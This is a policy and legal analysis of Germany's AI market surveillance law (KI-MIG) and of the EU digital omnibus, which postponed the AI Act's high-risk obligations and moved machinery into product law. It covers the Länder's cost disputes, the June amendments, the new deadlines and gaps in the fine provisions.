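The Bundesrat also wanted the Länder to have a year's grace before they had to supervise their own public bodies. The government refused because the Bundesnetzagentur would have had to supervise those bodies during that year, which the government considered constitutionally doubtful even for a short time. The Länder therefore became responsible on 29 July 2026, whether or not they had an authority ready.

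The Länder also disputed the estimate that the law would cause them one-off costs of only €28,000, or €1,750 per Land, including municipalities. They said they had been given too little time to answer the cost survey reliably, and that supervising their own bodies was a new task that first appeared in the cabinet bill. The government saw no concrete evidence that its figures were wrong, and added that under the Basic Law whoever carries out a task pays for it. That may be correct constitutional law, but it does not make €28,000 a plausible estimate for new supervisory structures in 16 Länder.

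The law requires the Bundesnetzagentur to publish the contact details of all the authorities. This gives companies one place to find out which authority is responsible, but they may still have to go elsewhere for a decision. Even the coalition regarded the matter as unfinished, since the resolution the Bundestag passed with the law, reproduced in the Bundesrat's *Beschluss des Deutschen Bundestages* (2026), called for further work towards a one-stop shop "within the federal order".

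### What the June amendments changed

CDU/CSU and SPD revised the bill in June after a trial run with authorities and companies exposed practical problems. They left the division of responsibilities and the make-up of the chamber largely unchanged. Most of their changes concern cooperation and later review.

The best-known addition is a federal-Länder committee on AI, in which the market surveillance authorities can compare actual cases. According to the Bundestag report, the exchange is not binding. The law says that the coordination centre "can" set up the committee, but it does not have to. The centre may now also offer training and recommendations for inspections on its own initiative, whereas under the cabinet bill it mostly had to wait for requests. These non-binding recommendations can cover risks such as discrimination. For a small Land authority that does not yet know what to ask,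 the centre's ability to act without a request is probably more useful than the committee.

The coalition also added a register of high-risk systems in critical infrastructure, such as energy and water supply. The AI Act requires such a register at national level, but the cabinet bill had omitted it. Providers must enter their systems before putting them on the market, and federal bodies must register before using them. Public bodies of the Länder are exempt. Supervisors can use the register, but it is closed to the public, including outside researchers. The Greens wanted a public register of AI in the federal administration, including its effects on fundamental rights, but did not get one.

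The government had already planned a review after three years, and the amendments added an earlier one. By 29 January 2028, the government must examine how the authorities are working together and carrying out their tasks. By 29 July 2029, it must assess whether the structure is effective, low in bureaucracy and friendly to innovation. For the second review, it must consider the views of companies, consumer groups, trade unions and employers, and ask the authorities whether they have enough money, technology and staff. It must report to the Bundestag on both reviews.

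The Bundestag's digital committee also committed to consulting officials, companies, researchers and civil society every six months. The resolution calls for the Bundesnetzagentur to develop measures of the quality of its advice, but not of its enforcement, such as the number of inspections or how long complaints take to resolve.

### The start on 29 July 2026

The Bundesnetzagentur took up its new powers on the day the law came into force. Its president, Klaus Müller, promised to protect security and fundamental rights and to promote innovation. He called the agency "an enabler and point of contact for the whole AI ecosystem".

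The Bundesnetzagentur's advice service, the AI Service Desk, was already running. Aimed mainly at small companies and start-ups, it offers information on European guidelines, help with training staff, and an online tool that gives a first estimate of a system's risk category. The sandbox had not yet opened, but the agency said companies would be able to develop, train, test and validate systems there, which is more than the regulatory guidance offered in the cabinet bill.

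The law requires the chamber to give the Bundestag its first annual report by 31 March 2027. The report will cover only the last five months of 2026, but it will be the first time the chamber must account to parliament for its supervision of the federal police and other federal bodies.

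## Germany and the postponement of the AI Act through the digital omnibus (2025 to 2026)

The EU's digital omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026, two days before the KI-MIG. It postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems by 12 to 16 months and ended the Act's direct application to most AI in machinery. Germany had wanted more time since May 2025, and exempting industrial AI became a priority for Chancellor Merz in 2026.

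### What Berlin asked for

Wildberger called for companies to have more time to implement the AI Act three weeks after he took office. He also considered some of its provisions already outdated, according to Table.Media's *Wildberger discusses implementation pause* (2025). Fabian Mehring, Bavaria's digital minister, also called for more time that month and says he was the first in Germany to do so publicly. He recalled in a statement from the Bayerische Staatsregierung (2026) that the demand had seemed hopeless at the time.

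On 6 June 2025 Wildberger raised the matter, in more guarded terms, with the EU's telecoms ministers in Luxembourg. Table.Media quoted him as saying that Germany was "very open to reviewing the extension of implementation deadlines" because the technical standards were late. He named no new date. Heise online reported that the Czech deputy industry minister, Jan Kavalírek, proposed two more years for some parts of the Act. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, warned that even discussing a delay would make companies less willing to apply EU rules, but she did not rule one out if the standards were not ready in time.

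In July 2025, 50 European business leaders asked for a two-year postponement, according to Out-Law's *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). The ZVEI, which represents Germany's electrical and digital industry, wanted a permanent exemption from the AI Act for products already covered by EU product law, according to its lobby register entry, *Rahmenbedingungen für Industrial AI verbessern* (2025). Under such an exemption, a manufacturer of industrial robots would have to comply only with the product law, whereas a delay would have given it more time to comply with both laws.

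Germany and France held a digital summit in Berlin in November 2025. Merz later said it showed what the two countries wanted to achieve together in digitising Europe. The Commission published its omnibus proposal on 19 November.

Opening the Hannover Messe industrial fair on 19 April 2026, Merz went beyond asking for a delay. He promised to push for easier AI rules and "if possible" to free industrial AI from the AI Act's "too narrow corset", according to heise online's *Chancellor Merz*. He argued that the rules dated from a time when nobody could foresee how widely industry would use AI. Reuters' *Germany’s Merz says industrial AI needs less stringent EU regulation* (2026) reports that he thought consumer AI needed less freedom than industrial AI. The next day, he told companies that his government was open to changing the EU's data protection regulation and other rules if they needed this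 to make better use of their data (Merz, 2026, *Rede von Bundeskanzler Friedrich Merz*).

A month after saying in Hanover what he himself would do, Merz spoke for the government. On 20 May he told the ZVEI's annual meeting that "we" had worked in the omnibus talks to exempt machinery largely from the AI Act (Merz, 2026, *Rede von Bundeskanzler Friedrich Merz*). This is good evidence of Germany's position in Brussels, though Merz was addressing an industry that had just benefited and had reason to emphasise his own part.

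The coalition parties' own views are harder to identify. In the Bundestag digital committee's report of 10 June 2026, neither the CDU/CSU nor the SPD commented on the postponement, but together they proposed the amendments that adapted the KI-MIG to it. The Left demanded that the government oppose any delay or weakening of AI rules at EU level. The Greens wanted the government to defend the AI Act's existing limits on security authorities' use of AI. The SPD voted against the Green motion, but the vote is weak evidence of its view on those limits because the motion contained 21 demands.

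### The case for delay and the case against

The AI Act describes its requirements in general terms. For example, a provider must ensure that a high-risk system is accurate and robust, but the Act does not say how accurate a program that ranks job applicants has to be or how to test it. European standards are meant to supply this detail. A company that follows a recognised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. Without a standard, it has to work out its own method, which an authority might reject.

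Wildberger and Mehring both made this argument. Mehring warned that if negotiators missed the August 2026 deadline, companies would face the central rules for high-risk systems without the standards or clarifications that the EU had yet to provide. The digital business federation BVDW made a similar argument about the transparency duties for generative AI, which it wanted to start on 2 February 2027 or six months after the code of practice was finished, whichever was later.

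The argument is strong for small companies, which cannot easily pay for their own methods. It is weaker as a reason for postponing everything, since companies can understand some duties without a standard, such as keeping records or having a person oversee a system. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attribute the postponement to the late standards and also to the late creation of national authorities, which Wildberger had not mentioned in Luxembourg. Germany, whose own authorities were almost a year late, had contributed to that problem.

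The main objection to the postponement is that people affected by high-risk systems must wait longer for the AI Act's protection. A job applicant rejected by software in 2027 can still rely on data protection and anti-discrimination law. But until December of that year, the Act does not require the provider to manage the system's risks or the employer to have a competent person oversee it.

Some high-risk systems may remain exempt for much longer. Those already on the market when the duties begin are covered only if their design later changes significantly. If one unit was sold before that date, all later units of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. A hiring program first sold in November 2027 could therefore still be on sale, unchanged, in 2031 without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030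 even if their design has not changed.

The original Act contained a similar exception, but the delay gives providers 16 more months to use it. In Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, the Green MEP Sergey Lagodinsky warned that this gave providers an incentive to bring the riskiest systems to market early, because those systems have the most obligations. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, feared a race to market for the same reason. How serious this becomes depends on what counts as a significant change. Many providers update their software constantly, so they may find it hard to keep the exception.

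Delay also penalises companies that prepared on time, because they have paid for compliance work that their competitors can now put off. In *A view from Brussels*, the European director of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, recalled that everyone had begun working towards August 2026. Virkkunen's warning of June 2025 points to a longer-term problem, since a company that has seen one deadline move may well wait to see whether the next one does.

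### The new dates

The Commission proposed that the high-risk duties begin a set time after it confirmed that standards or other aids were available, with a final deadline in case they never were. This closely followed the logic of the German argument, because companies would have to comply once they could know how. But nobody could predict when that would be, and the IAPP column called the timeline "very clunky and uncertain" for companies and regulators.

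Parliament and Council removed the condition and turned the Commission's final deadlines into fixed dates. They also shortened the extra time that providers of generative AI systems already on the market have to start marking output as artificial in a form that machines can detect.

| Rules | Original date | Commission proposal | Adopted date |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems under Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after confirmation, at the latest 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
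| High-risk systems under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after confirmation, at the latest 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI output, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |

Fixed dates make planning easier, but if the standards are ready much earlier, people wait longer than necessary for protection, and if they are late again, the dispute of 2025 could return. Under the recitals, the Commission should have the supporting measures in place in good time, but the regulation provides for no further automatic delay.

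The BVDW got very little of what it wanted. The transparency duties began on 2 August 2026 as planned, except that existing systems got four more months to comply with the marking duty. Parliament and Council also tightened the Act by banning, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also applies to providers of general image software if such results are foreseeable and they have not taken reasonable precautions.

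The negotiators had expected to agree in late April 2026, but disagreement over the product laws in Annex I delayed them, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. They reached a provisional deal on 7 May. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council approved it on 29 June. The regulation, procedure 2025/0359 (COD), is dated 8 July and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. It entered into force three days later, less than a week before the original Annex III deadline.

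### Machinery: fewer laws, similar requirements

Annex I of the AI Act divides EU product laws into two sections. For products under the laws in Section A, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly alongside the product law. For products under the laws in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the EU instead writes corresponding requirements into the product law. The omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

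Under the original AI Act, the manufacturer of a robot arm that uses a camera and AI to stop when a worker comes too close would have had to meet both the AI Act and the EU's Machinery Regulation from August 2027. Now the Machinery Regulation alone will contain the technical requirements. The Commission must add rules on AI to it that apply by 2 August 2028 and give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. These rules must reflect the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Until there are standards for AI under machinery law, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

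The AI requirements will therefore apply to the robot through machinery law. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, describes machinery law as the new "primary framework" for AI with a safety function in a machine. Manufacturers avoid overlapping duties under two laws, but Merz's phrase "largely exempt" overstates the change. Its extent depends on what the Commission writes.

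The list of requirements to be carried over omits Article 26, which sets out the duties of those who use high-risk systems. Under that article, employers must inform staff and their representatives before they use such a system at work. The AI Act no longer imposes this duty for the robot arm, and the omnibus does not require the Commission to add it to machinery law.

The omnibus narrows the definition of a safety component, so an AI function that merely optimises the robot's cutting speed counts as one only if its failure would endanger people or property. The recitals exclude systems intended solely for convenience, efficiency or better performance. This clarification helps all manufacturers, including those whose products remain in Section A.

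Germany got its exemption for machinery, but the ZVEI had asked for much more. The other eleven of the twelve product laws in Section A stay there. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where it can limit particular AI Act duties because a product law already protects people equally well. Manufacturers of lifts or medical devices may therefore get some relief later, but they still have to deal with both the AI Act and their product law. Merz had wanted to free industrial AI in general, but achieved this for only one sector, though an important one for Germany. Hannover Messe's *EU Relaxes Key AI Requirements for the Mechanical Engineering Industry* (2026) presented the deal as a response to industry's warnings about overregulation.

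### What changed in the KI-MIG

On 10 June 2026, six days before the European Parliament adopted its position, the Bundestag's digital committee inserted changes into the German law based on the EU compromise text. The changes allow the coordination centre to help machinery inspectors with difficult AI cases, even though the inspectors will be applying machinery law and no longer the AI Act. The Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health keeps its task of supporting the inspectors with specialist knowledge.

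A third amendment extends testing under real conditions to high-risk AI in the products that remain in Section A. Lift manufacturers, for example, can now submit a test plan under § 14 and treat 30 days without a reply as approval. Machinery has moved to Section B, where the omnibus lets each member state create its own framework for tests, which it must first notify to the Commission. The KI-MIG contains no such framework, so for now machine manufacturers, whose sector Merz wanted to help, lack the option that lift manufacturers have.

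The move also appears to divide supervision in a way the government had wanted to avoid. Under § 2, product inspectors supervise AI under the AI Act only where the product falls under Section A. If a machine contains software that infers the operators' emotions to rate their performance, the ban on such systems at work still applies, but the Bundesnetzagentur would now be responsible for enforcing it, while the machinery inspectors would check the rest of the machine.

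The omnibus transfers some supervision from the Bundesnetzagentur to the Commission's AI Office. The AI Office now has sole responsibility for many AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities keep some sectors and remain responsible for most other companies that use these systems. For example, the Bundesnetzagentur would still supervise a German firm's use of a chatbot from a large AI company, while the AI Office would supervise the chatbot's provider.

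But the agency also gains the task of supplying AI documentation to bodies that protect fundamental rights. These bodies can no longer use Article 77 to demand it directly from companies. They must request it from the market surveillance authority, which has to obtain it from the company if necessary and pass it on without undue delay. They keep any powers under other laws to request it from companies directly.

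The later dates give the Bundesnetzagentur time to hire and train staff before the largest part of its work begins. They also make the first review of the KI-MIG less useful. The government must complete it by 29 January 2028, only eight weeks after the duties for Annex III systems start and six months before those for Annex I. By then, the government can judge how well the authorities cooperate, but hardly how well they supervise high-risk AI.

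In the text of the KI-MIG published by the Bundesregierung, § 15, which sets the smaller national fines, still covers breaches of the AI Act "in der Fassung vom 13. Juni 2024" (as worded on 13 June 2024). German penalty rules often specify the version of an EU law so that people can know in advance what is punishable. The rules on the much larger European fines, in §§ 16 and 17, give no date, so they seem to include later changes to the Act, such as the new ban on intimate images.

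The KI-MIG does not specify how the fixed reference applies to duties that the omnibus has changed. In the 2024 version, for example, the duty to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights begins on 2 August 2026. An authority probably could not fine anyone for neglecting it before December 2027, because the AI Act takes precedence over national law and now imposes the duty only from then. If the EU rewrites the wording of a duty listed in § 15, however, the Bundestag will probably have to update the reference before German authorities can fine a company for breaching the new version.
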